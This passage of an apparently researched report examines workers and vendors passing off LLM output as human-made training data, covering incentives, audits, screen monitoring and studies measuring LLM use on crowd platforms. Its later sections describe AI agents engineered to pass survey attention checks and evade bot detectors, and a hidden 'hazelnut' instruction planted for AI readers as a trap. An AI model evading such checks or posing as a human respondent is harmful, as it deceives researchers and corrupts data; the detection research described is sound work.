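A developer that is happy with synthetic data has little reason to buy it at the price of human work. Even if a synthetic item sold as human-made is excellent, the developer could have generated something similar for far less, as in the earlier example of a $20 rubric that costs $0.50 to generate. For simple labels, Donhauser and colleagues paid £0.41 per sentence for three crowd workers. They estimated that an LLM run on one's own hardware would cost at most $0.0025 per sentence, and that GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about $0.36.

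The developer would also get better synthetic data by making its own. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that NVIDIA has used to make data for its Nemotron models. The user specifies the range of topics and types of item, generates a small sample, revises the instructions and then runs the full job. Automatic checks reject bad items, and the tool can keep a record of how the model produced each item. A developer that buys laundered data doesn't know which model or prompt produced it, or what the seller discarded. The seller also saves the most money by using a cheap model, which the developer might not have chosen.

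A defender of the quality view could reply that some workers who sell model output as their own add value. A worker might generate five answers, choose the best and correct its mistakes, and the result might be better than either the worker or the model could produce alone. That is a real service, but the worker could sell it openly. If developers would pay less for it knowing how it was made, the worker gains the difference by deceiving them.

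The more serious problem is that developers cannot control a training mixture without knowing what is in it. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With enough training data, a mixture with one third synthetic textbooks beat web text alone, but one with two thirds did worse. A mixture with one third model-rephrased web pages let models reach the same performance five to ten times faster when trained on larger amounts of data, but rephrased text on its own gave no such advantage. Developers usually add paid human data later in training, where the best proportions may differ, but they still need to know the proportions to adjust them.

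The results from Ashok and May imply that the more synthetic data a developer makes for itself, the more it needs the data it buys as human-made to be genuine. Suppose a developer needs 5,000 fact-checking items and buys them all from a vendor that has secretly generated 400. The set is 8% synthetic, and the model's performance will hardly drop. Now suppose the developer saves money by generating 4,500 items itself and buying 500, of which the vendor has again generated 400. The developer thinks 10% of the set is human-made, but only 2% is, which is in the range where performance falls sharply.

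Hidden synthetic data can also spoil a developer's experiments on whether it still needs human-made data. If the developer compares its own synthetic data with "human" data that is mostly synthetic too, it will find little difference and may stop paying for human work that would have helped. Researchers have the same problem. Donhauser and colleagues forbade outside help but could not rule out that some of their crowd workers and students had used LLMs.

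### Facts, code and opinions

The quality view works best where a developer can check an item without knowing who made it.

| What the developer orders | What it can check | How much a hidden model matters |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Whether the code passes | Little, apart from the price |
| Maths problems | Whether the answer is right | Little, apart from the price |
| Questions about a supplied text | Whether the text supports the answer | Little, if enough human items remain |
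| Category labels with clear instructions | Agreement with a sample of expert labels | Little on easy tasks, more on hard ones |
| People's opinions or preferences | Only whether the answer is plausible | A great deal |
| Examples of how a group of people write | Only whether the text is plausible | A great deal |

For code and maths, checking can make synthetic data better than human data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on synthetic items that passed a check outperformed models trained on unchecked ones, and sometimes models trained on the full human-written dataset. In *Synthetic Data RL* (2025), models trained on synthetic tasks scored 91.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and outperformed versions trained on human data. A weak test can let bad code through whether a person or a model wrote it.

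Opinions are different because the developer is buying information about people. Ashok and May cite Li and colleagues, who found synthetic data less useful for more subjective tasks, and Bisbee and colleagues, who found models unreliable substitutes for respondents in political surveys. Suppose 60 of 100 tenants prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a long one. A model that chooses the short answer 97 times out of 100 identifies the majority preference, but its labels put the minority at 3 percent instead of 40. Consistency made ChatGPT look good in the comparison by Gilardi and colleagues, but it is a fault when the labels are supposed to show how people differ.

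Using several models may partly solve this problem. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that also divided people, so their disagreement can help a developer find contested questions, but it does not show how many people hold each view or who those people are.

The people whom models represent worst are likely to lose most when synthetic data replaces human data. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that model collapse would most harm marginalised communities and those with little training data. A developer that pays Swahili speakers for their opinions may do so because its models lack information about them, and answers generated by a model cannot supply it.

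## The case that contracts, monitoring and reputation are enough

Most employers cannot watch every hour of work, so they rely on a contract, some checking and the worker's wish to keep the job. Vendors argue that the same methods work for human data. A data worker who submits model output risks losing the payment and the account, and a vendor that delivers bad data risks losing the client. If those losses are large enough, few people will pass off synthetic data as human-made, even when the checks are poor.

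The rules are already in place. Outlier is a Scale AI platform where freelancers write prompts and rank model answers. Its *Community Guidelines* require freelancers to do every task alone, without bots or outside tools unless an administrator requires them. Workers who break the rules can lose tasks or their accounts. Data companies told Dzieza they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and stop workers from using AI.

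### When honesty pays

The rubric in the earlier example sells for $20, costs $12 to write honestly and costs $0.50 to generate. Let P be the price, d the detection rate and V the profit that the seller expects from future work. An honest seller earns P − 12 now and keeps V. A launderer spends $0.50, and keeps P and V only if the check misses the item. Honesty pays at least as well when

P − 12 + V ≥ (1 − d)(P + V) − 0.50

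which simplifies to

d(P + V) ≥ 11.50

The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the saving from using a model.

V depends on how long the seller expects the work to last. An honest seller makes $8 on each rubric. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of profit on the next rubric is worth today. It is lower if the seller is impatient or if the next rubric might never come. Adding up the discounted profit on all future rubrics gives V = 8δ/(1 − δ).

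| Discount factor | Further rubrics expected, ignoring impatience | Value of future work | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | $8 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 9 | $72 | 12.5% |

In the bottom row, a check that misses seven out of eight laundered items is still good enough. This is the best argument for the vendors' position, because it doesn't depend on accurate detection tools. It also gives developers a reason to pay more than the work costs, because a cheat stands to lose the $8 margin.

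The condition assumes that a seller who gets caught loses future work. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch investigated a black market in Outlier accounts and paid $70 to someone offering an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. If a banned worker can get a working account at that price, the ban costs about two hours' pay, plus whatever the platform withholds. Platforms therefore have good reason to check who is using an account.

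### Work that can stop without warning

Many data workers have little reason to expect nine more tasks. One writer Dzieza interviewed was counting on a Mercor project to pay the first and last month's rent on a flat. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) reports that Outlier releases tasks in batches and that workers do not know when the next one will come. The article covers a report by the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works, who interviewed 35 people.

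Waiting for tasks is often unpaid, which makes future work less valuable. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

Mercor's Musen project, which tagged videos for Meta, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* quotes contractors who said managers had told them it would run until the end of the year. Mercor ended it on 11 November 2025, citing changes in the project's scope, Ngo (2025) reports in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor replied that its work is temporary and project-based and that some reported details were inaccurate,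 without specifying which. The following spring, Meta paused its work with Mercor after a data breach. Contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours, whatever their own conduct, according to a source in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026).

A sudden cancellation takes future work away from honest and dishonest workers alike. Workers who know this could happen after any task will value future work less throughout the project. If a worker's estimate of the chance of another task falls from 90% to 50%, the detection rate needed to keep that worker honest rises from 12.5% to 41%. An announced end date would also weaken the incentive to be honest, but mainly on the last few tasks, which the vendor could check more closely. Remotasks' *Community Guidelines* promise advance notice of changes to the availability of work, but only "when feasible".

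Pay cuts, like the drop from $21 to $16 an hour when Mercor reopened the Musen work, have a similar effect. The same percentage cut would lower the rubric's price from $20 to $15.24 and the honest seller's margin from $8 to $3.24. The detection rate needed would then be 26%, even with a discount factor of 0.9. In its offer email, Mercor explained the lower rate by promising steadier work and higher caps on hours. If Mercor kept that promise, the extra work would make up for some of the loss.

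Penalties for slow work can undermine penalties for cheating. Outlier workers told DiPLab's researchers that tasks usually had a limit of around 20 minutes and that going over it halved their pay. In the rubric example, an honest worker who runs over would receive $10 for work that cost $12, while a launderer would finish in time and receive $20. This raises the gain from laundering from $11.50 to $21.50, which is more than the full $20 price. Without future work at stake, even a check that caught every laundered item would not make honesty the better choice. With $72 of future work at stake, the check would have to catch 23% of laundered items instead of 12.5%.

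Insecurity may make some workers more careful. People with no other income have more to lose from a ban, and several of Dzieza's interviewees were in that position. But the fear of losing work discourages laundering only if honest workers are safer than dishonest ones. One interviewee, a television writer, noticed that people who admitted on Slack that a task had run over were sometimes gone the next day. He began reading instructions with the timer off and finishing tasks unpaid. Someone with less time for unpaid work might use a chatbot instead, as the retail expert did when her target time shrank.

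### Why a vendor might not look

Developers rely on vendors to catch dishonest workers, but a vendor that does so has less to sell. Suppose a vendor has promised 1,000 rubrics at $20 each and pays workers $12 per rubric, but workers have generated 200 of them with AI. A check that would find all 200 costs $1 per rubric, or $1,000 in total. If the vendor discards the 200, refuses to pay for them and cannot replace them before the deadline, it also loses $1,600 in profit. Checking therefore costs the vendor $2,600.

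A vendor that doesn't check for synthetic rubrics loses money only if the developer notices them. Refunding the 200 rubrics would cost $4,000, so if no future orders are at stake, checking pays only when the developer has at least a 65% chance of noticing. If discovery would also cost the vendor $20,000 in future profit, that threshold falls to about 11%.

The vendor may also prefer not to check, because it can then blame the workers. If it checks, finds the 200 rubrics and delivers them anyway, it is knowingly deceiving its client.

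Vendors can lose a large share of their revenue when one client leaves. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that a single client sometimes provides 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while large technology companies can move work between vendors. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue and ended its contract with Appen in 2024. In 2025, Google also moved to cut ties with Scale, which reportedly got about a fifth of its income from Google.

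However, neither case shows that clients punish laundering. Google told the Guardian that it left Appen to improve efficiency, and it reportedly left Scale because Meta had bought 49% of the company and might learn Google's plans. Honesty about the data would not have saved either contract. Vendors that can lose a large client for such reasons will value future orders less, just as workers do when projects end suddenly. Silva also describes pressure from clients on prices and deadlines, which makes it more costly for vendors to throw work away.

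Withholding pay creates another bad incentive, because a vendor that refuses to pay for a suspicious rubric but delivers it anyway saves $12 and still collects $20. The petition *Stop Outlier AI Scale AI from withholding earned wages from contractors* alleges that Outlier closed the accounts of hundreds of people who had followed the rules, and that it kept their earnings. The petition does not show that Outlier sold the rejected work. A Scale spokesperson had earlier said that almost all payments were on time and that the company resolved more than 90% of payment queries within three days (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Developers could remove this incentive by requiring vendors either to pay for flagged work or to delete it.

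### What a better contract could do

Audits work better against a vendor than against an individual worker. Suppose the developer checks 200 rubrics chosen at random from the earlier vendor's 1,000, of which 300 were secretly generated. The check catches only half of the generated rubrics and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, so a single flag is weak evidence. But the developer should expect about 37 flags, compared with 10 from an honest vendor, which would rarely get as many as 20. If the developer can refuse the whole order, the vendor is risking $20,000 to save $3,450, and a chance of exposure of about 17% is enough to deter it.

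A vendor that generates only 30 of the 1,000 would produce about 13 flags, which an honest vendor could easily get by chance. Audits are therefore better at limiting laundering than at ending it. They also require the developer to know how often its check flags honest work.

**Clawbacks** let a developer recover money if it discovers laundering after paying, which may happen because a former employee talks or detection tools improve. If a developer has a 20% chance of catching an item at delivery and a 30% chance of later catching one it missed, the overall detection rate is 44%. That is enough to deter a seller who expects one more rubric, whereas 20% is not. Clawbacks are easier to use against vendors than against workers, who may have spent the money and have no record of a task they did a year ago.

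**Warranties** can add a penalty, K, to the refund, which changes the condition to d(P + V + K) ≥ 11.50. With a detection rate of 10% and no future work, a penalty of $95 per rubric is enough. A vendor that promises only that it knows of no synthetic data has a reason to avoid finding out, so a warranty that makes it pay whether or not it knew gives it more reason to check its workers.

False positives limit how large the penalty can be. If a check flags a share d of laundered rubrics and a share f of honest ones, the total loss after a flag must be at least $11.50/(d − f) to deter laundering. An honest vendor suffers that loss on a share f of its rubrics, and will refuse the contract if the average loss per rubric exceeds its $8 margin. At these prices, a penalty can work only if the check flags laundered rubrics at least 2.4 times as often as honest ones. A check that flags 10% of laundered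 rubrics and 5% of honest ones is not accurate enough, because the loss would have to be $230, which would cost an honest vendor an average of $11.50 per rubric.

**Paying by the hour** reduces what workers gain by using AI, because someone who generates a ten-hour rubric in ten minutes should earn only ten minutes' pay. Similarly, a vendor that bills by the hour would have to invent hours to keep the savings from synthetic work, which leaves false records for an auditor to find. But if the vendor drops workers who miss a target time, hourly pay becomes much like a fixed price per task. If it sets no target, workers have little reason to hurry, so somebody has to check that the hours are real.

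### The cost of watching workers

Screen recording is one way to check. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an Outlier notice from August 2026 under which some projects capture the worker's screen about once a minute. The captures can include private messages and other tabs. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation.

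If a chatbot is on screen for 20 seconds, a screenshot taken once a minute has about a one in three chance of showing it. Over five separate uses, the chance that at least one is caught is 87%. That would be a strong deterrent if workers had no other device, but a worker can read the task from the screen and ask a chatbot on a phone.

Under the same notice, automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Mistakes harm honest workers and also weaken deterrence. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of honest rubrics and the worker lost the account each time, an honest worker would last 20 rubrics on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 12.5% to 23%, because honesty would give less protection and future work would be worth less. An appeal that cleared most of the wrongly accused would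 undo much of this damage.

There is little public evidence on how often vendors wrongly accuse people. In *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (Glassdoor, 2026), an anonymous reviewer says Outlier closed their account for alleged violations, including AI-generated content, after they had received full marks in a quality review. The reviewer believed Outlier's own AI suggestion tool was the cause. Nobody has verified these claims.

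In October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale over Outlier's wider data collection (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). The complaints were made under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each concerns an individual worker. The complaints allege that Outlier tracks people with advertising and analytics tools, makes them repeat face checks run by the company Persona, and does not answer their requests for their own data. According to the French complaint, one tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds.

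Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), it said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. It also said that workers turn on the separate screen recorder themselves. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when they were reported in late October and early November.

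Scale's defence is stronger for some of these tools than for others. Face checks make it harder to sell an account or return after a ban, though they don't show who wrote an answer. A typing log could reveal that someone pasted in a finished rubric. Telling LinkedIn, Facebook or TikTok which page a worker has open seems unlikely to help catch anyone, so Outlier could probably stop without making laundering easier.

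Collecting more data also means that a breach can do more harm. After the Mercor breach, one lawsuit alleged that the company had left more than 40,000 people exposed to identity theft and fraud, according to The Next Web (2026). Mercor faced at least seven class actions within weeks, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal. Experts with other ways to earn a living may decide that the work isn't worth the risk, and they are often the people developers most want to hire.

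Workers' consent may not settle the legal question either. Scale stressed consent in its public reply, but Popular AI points out that Scale's screen-monitoring notice relies on "legitimate interests" instead. Workers can refuse the recording, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. Under the GDPR, a company relying on legitimate interests must weigh its own needs against the rights of the people it monitors. For screen recording, the outcome depends partly on how many workers are submitting model output.

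## How often crowd workers submit model output

There seems to be no public count of how many workers on paid AI training projects submit model output. Researchers have instead measured how often it happens on crowd platforms, where academics pay people a dollar or two to fill in a survey or do a short writing task. Estimates range from under 1% to over 80%, partly because researchers measured different things.

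### Summaries of medical papers

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate that is still cited. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. Chatbots can easily do this task, which people find tedious. A study from before ChatGPT existed had used the same task, so the researchers had 128 summaries that people must have written themselves.

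Researchers added 320 summaries written by ChatGPT to a set written by people, and trained a small language model to tell them apart. The model was right 99% of the time on summaries held back from training, and 97% of the time when the summaries were of abstracts it hadn't seen. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be synthetic. The published range of 33% to 46% comes from these two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is wider because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

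The task page also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier did not use. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, often from the abstract. All 15 summaries that the classifier flagged at the stricter cut-off involved pasting, and most had little text in common with the abstract, so the pasted words probably came from a chatbot. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed in full. That is reassuring, but with only five summaries, a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of honest ones would still flag none about one time in 20.

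*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger follow-up. Four to six weeks after the Mechanical Turk study, the researchers gave the same task to 161 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Nobody told them whether they could use an LLM. The estimated synthetic share was 33% to 35% across three ways of counting, with confidence intervals from about 26% to 43%. Andrew Gordon, a co-author, works for Prolific, which had nothing obvious to gain from a high figure.

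The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries that involved pasting and 9% of the others. Workers may have retyped some of that 9% from a chatbot's answer. If all of the 9% were false alarms, and the classifier made them equally often on pasted summaries, about 27% of all the summaries would be model output.

### Asking people not to use a chatbot

The same paper tested whether researchers could prevent this. It randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups, all with the same summarising task. Some workers were asked directly not to use LLMs, some were asked more mildly to use their own words, and some received neither request. Some also saw the abstract as an image, so they could not copy its text, or worked on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

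An estimated 27.6% of summaries were synthetic when workers received no request and faced no hurdle, compared with 15.9% when they received a direct request and saw the abstract as an image. The mild request made almost no difference, while the direct request and both hurdles each had a statistically significant effect.

Workers face no penalty for ignoring a bare request not to use LLMs, so the incentive calculations for rubrics imply that the request would have no effect. Evidently some workers follow a clear rule simply because it is a rule, or had not realised that the client minded. Commercial platforms such as Outlier already forbid outside tools, so the rate of LLM use among workers told not to use them is a better guide to data work than the rate among workers given no such instruction.

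The measures had drawbacks too. Blocking paste removes one of the best signs of LLM use, because workers can retype a chatbot's answer instead, and their keystrokes then look fairly ordinary. Workers who read the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's key terms, perhaps because they became wary of reusing its phrases.

Summaries that the classifier flagged kept 40% of those key terms, compared with 31% for the rest, which supports the view that synthetic data can be good data. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity between texts, compared with 27.1% for the summaries that the classifier labelled human. Some of this difference may come from the method, since a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style will pick out texts that resemble each other. Still, a developer that pays 100 people in order to get 100 ways of writing a summary would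 lose much of that variety if they submitted model output.

The trial also showed that asking workers directly misses much of their LLM use. Strong signs, such as an impossibly fast finish or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, identified 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted using an LLM. Among all 720 participants, about 6% admitted it, far below the classifier's estimates.

### What people admit and what researchers notice

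People are more willing to admit using LLMs when asked about their habits in general. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked about 800 Prolific users whether they had used LLMs to answer open-ended survey questions, promising that admitting it would not affect their eligibility for future studies. 34% said they had. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that about a quarter of the participants used LLMs sometimes and fewer than 10% very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many users said they turned to AI when instructions were unclear.

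That 34% is a share of people, and the share of answers must be lower. If "sometimes" means one answer in five and "very often" means four in five, workers used LLMs for roughly 12% of the answers. Some of that use would have been light editing.

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) compares written answers from four surveys run in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, with answers from three run in 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5, asked to identify AI-generated answers, flagged an average of 6% of the 2021 answers, which must be false alarms, and 31% of the later ones. If it caught every synthetic answer and its false-alarm rate stayed the same, the true share in the later surveys would be about 26%.

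There are good reasons to distrust that figure. The surveys covered different topics, and two of the early ones recruited through Reddit and Craigslist, while the later ones used Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The choice of detector also matters heavily, because GPT-4 flagged 42% of the answers from 2021. A stricter method, which looked for answers almost identical to ones the researchers had generated in advance, flagged only 2% to 3% of the later answers. This method would miss anyone who worded the prompt differently or edited the result, so its estimate is close to a minimum.

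*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written text had noticed LLM use in their data. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. These figures do not measure how common the practice is. Even if only 1% of answers were synthetic, a researcher who collected 100 answers would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one, but might not notice it. The researchers who did notice LLM use mostly relied on an AI-like style or a suspiciously quick finish.

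Of the 44 survey respondents with suspect answers, 25 had excluded them, but six had kept them in the data with no special treatment. More than a third of the 100 had used crowd workers' text to train machine learning models, so some of the suspect answers have probably reached training sets already. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents also admitted using generative AI to answer some of its questions.

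### What keystrokes show

To detect model output, studies from 2025 relied more on how people entered their answers than on what they wrote. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers 928 Prolific participants in three studies between May and July. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers checked each flagged case by hand. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed, even though the studies tried to deter this. The text could have come from a chatbot, another person or a website. Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, so a buyer who kept only the best performers would have favoured them.

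Pasting alone is weaker evidence, because a person can also copy a question to look something up or paste in a draft of their own. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of the participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some of their answers were obviously a chatbot's. In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added several checks for bots. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste. White text on the page, invisible to people, told AI systems to include "hazelnut", and 1.6% of participants gave that answer. A few participants passed these checks but still submitted identical nonsense.

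*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports the widest gap between two platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy with 150 participants on Prolific and 100 on Mechanical Turk. Pasting, typing and other signs suggested that under 10% of the Prolific participants and over 80% of the Mechanical Turk participants had used an LLM for at least one written answer, although both groups had approval rates above 98% from earlier clients.

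Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and found no LLM use. But the rate was already under 10%, so they would have expected fewer than five users anyway, and chance could explain much of the drop. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste made the data worse. Their counts depend on their own judgement of the signs of LLM use, because nobody knew for certain who had used an LLM.

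### Agents that take the whole survey

A person who pastes in a model's answer still has to open the survey and click through it, but an AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself, can do all of that. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that this can work well. Westwood's agent used OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it received an invented age, income, education and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. Other software then moved the mouse and typed the answers one key at a time, with typing mistakes and corrections.

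The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. In one test, humans were told to type 17 and LLMs to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Its imitation was imperfect because it identified about 75% of US state capitals, a suspiciously high score, though its accuracy fell to 30% when it posed as someone who had not finished high school.

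Westwood's experiments show what an agent can do if someone uses it to answer a survey, but not how many people do this. He acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of the problem.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by the Prolific researcher Gordon and his colleagues, covers 5,200 people recruited from ten platforms in 13 separate samples. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples, and about 16% of the 400 responses in the other, which came from Mechanical Turk. The flagged Mechanical Turk responses looked like the work of old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers had real AI agents take the survey, the agents did better than people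 on nearly every measure.

Prolific, which funded the study, sells access to human participants and so benefits from a low figure. Westwood raised this objection with Retraction Watch and added that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not let other researchers use its tool. In a pilot, the tool correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people, but an agent built to evade it might escape detection. The participants also had high approval ratings, so the results are weaker evidence about newcomers.

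Gordon and others have made a similar complaint about Westwood. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he has not released his agent's code, and argue that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of the five declare ties to Prolific. They are right that the distinction matters, but a data worker with a genuine account could hand tasks to an agent without faking an identity.

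Researchers can also raise false alarms. One group suspected from response times that bots had entered its Prolific data, then acknowledged in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that response times could not prove this.

The most useful comparison so far, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), has no such tie to a platform. The researchers gave 12 tests for detecting AI to 211 people whom they watched in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed but ordinary AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which is not statistically different from the in-person rate, to 41% in a sample from Mechanical Turk. It was 20% on Qualtrics' panel.

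These rates are higher than Gordon's partly because the tests also flag people who paste in text or type in odd ways. Participants who failed a test rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than other participants did, and removing them brought the average rating on Mechanical Turk close to the in-person average.

### Why the estimates differ

Several studies report a figure for Prolific alone, so differences between platforms cannot explain why these figures vary.

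| Study | What it counted on Prolific | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rilla and colleagues | People who copied or pasted on one page | 45% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who said they had used LLMs on surveys | 34% |
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Summaries that a classifier judged synthetic, with no rule against LLMs | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | Answers in one 2024 survey that GPT-3.5 flagged | 18% |
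| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Summaries judged synthetic after a direct request, with the text as an image | 16% |
| Xu and Malkin | People with at least one suspect answer | Under 10% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | People who submitted text they could not have typed, despite deterrence | About 9% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% |

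Estimates vary partly because tasks differ. Workers have more reason to use a chatbot to summarise a medical abstract, which is dull work that chatbots do well, than to write a sentence about their own view of drones, which takes little effort. Rules matter too, since the rate for summaries fell by almost half after researchers asked workers not to use chatbots and made it harder to do so. Estimates also depend on whether a study counts answers or people. Someone who uses a chatbot for one answer in 20, at random, has a 40% chance of using it at least once in a ten-question survey, and a study that counts people will then record them as a user.

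The figures for Prolific have generally fallen since 2023, although far more people now use LLMs. Prolific may have become better at excluding workers who submit model output, since it now runs separate checks for pasted text and for agents. Workers may also have become better at hiding it, for example by retyping answers from a phone, so the recent figures are probably closer to minimums.

The choice of platform has an even larger effect. Mechanical Turk did far worse than Prolific each time researchers ran the same survey on both. One researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* compares using raw Mechanical Turk data to drinking from a river fed by a sewer. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026, so the platform's rates matter mainly as a warning about platforms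 that screen people poorly.

Prolific's funding does not seem to explain its good results, because independent researchers also found the lowest rate there. But the finding of under 1% covers only automated agents. In the same data, Gordon's team found signs that people were using LLMs for open-ended and difficult questions, which is the conduct most relevant to paid training data. For writing tasks by screened workers who know that LLMs are forbidden, a rate between 5% and 15% fits the evidence best. For unscreened workers, or for an easily automated task with no clear rule against LLMs, a third or more is plausible.

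### A study of paid training data

Applying these rates to training data takes some guesswork because the pay is so different. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues commissioned one agent from a designer who knew all their tests, and it passed every test it attempted. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) points out that this cost is what currently protects surveys, and that it is likely to fall. It already does little to deter a worker who can earn $860 for a rubric. But a lawyer on a well-paid project has more to lose than a survey taker, and the vendor may be recording the screen.

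Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, that could help show how pay affects AI use. They plan to recruit about 3,000 people from Prolific, with comparison groups from other platforms, and vary their pay. They will look for AI use through keystrokes, the text itself and participants' own reports. The trial runs until the end of December 2026, but because it uses surveys, it won't show how pay affects AI use on longer work such as a ten-hour rubric.

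To settle that, a developer could place ordinary-looking orders with several vendors and have independent researchers analyse the results. The vendors' staff should not know which orders belong to the study, because they might check those more carefully. The orders should include rubrics, ideal answers, stumpers and preference labels, because the temptation to use a model differs for each. The developer should vary pay and target times at random to show whether tight deadlines cause laundering or merely occur in the same projects.

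The researchers would also need people from the same professions to do the same tasks under supervision, as Zhang, Walatka and colleagues did for surveys. They could then measure the check's false-positive rate on this supervised work and its detection rate on deliberately generated items. They would need both rates to interpret the results. For example, if a check catches half of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, an order in which it flags 14% of items is 20% synthetic.

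Even with a perfect check, the study would need about 860 workers to estimate a rate of 10% to within two percentage points, and collecting many items from a few people would not be a substitute. To separate light assistance from laundering, the researchers should also credibly promise workers anonymity and ask what they used the model for.

Preference labels need another method, since a click contains no text to examine. Suppose supervised workers choose the same answer as a popular chatbot 70% of the time, and people who ask that chatbot match it 95% of the time. If remote workers match it 75% of the time, about a fifth of their labels probably came from the chatbot. This estimate assumes that the two groups would choose alike without a chatbot and that the researchers have guessed the right one, so they would need to repeat the calculation with several chatbots.

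## What is known about commercial data vendors

Nobody has yet published a comparable study of commercial data vendors, so public knowledge of their behavior comes from leaked documents and workers who talk to journalists. Of the two most detailed accounts, one covers Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024, and the other covers contractors who worked on OpenAI's models in 2026.

A worker who breaks a rule against using AI commits misconduct, which the worker's confession can establish. A vendor is negligent if it takes too little care to find out whether workers used AI, and showing this requires evidence about its checks. It commits fraud if it knowingly sells synthetic data as human-made. Proving fraud requires evidence of what the vendor knew, what it delivered and what it told the buyer.

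### Scale AI's work on Google's chatbot

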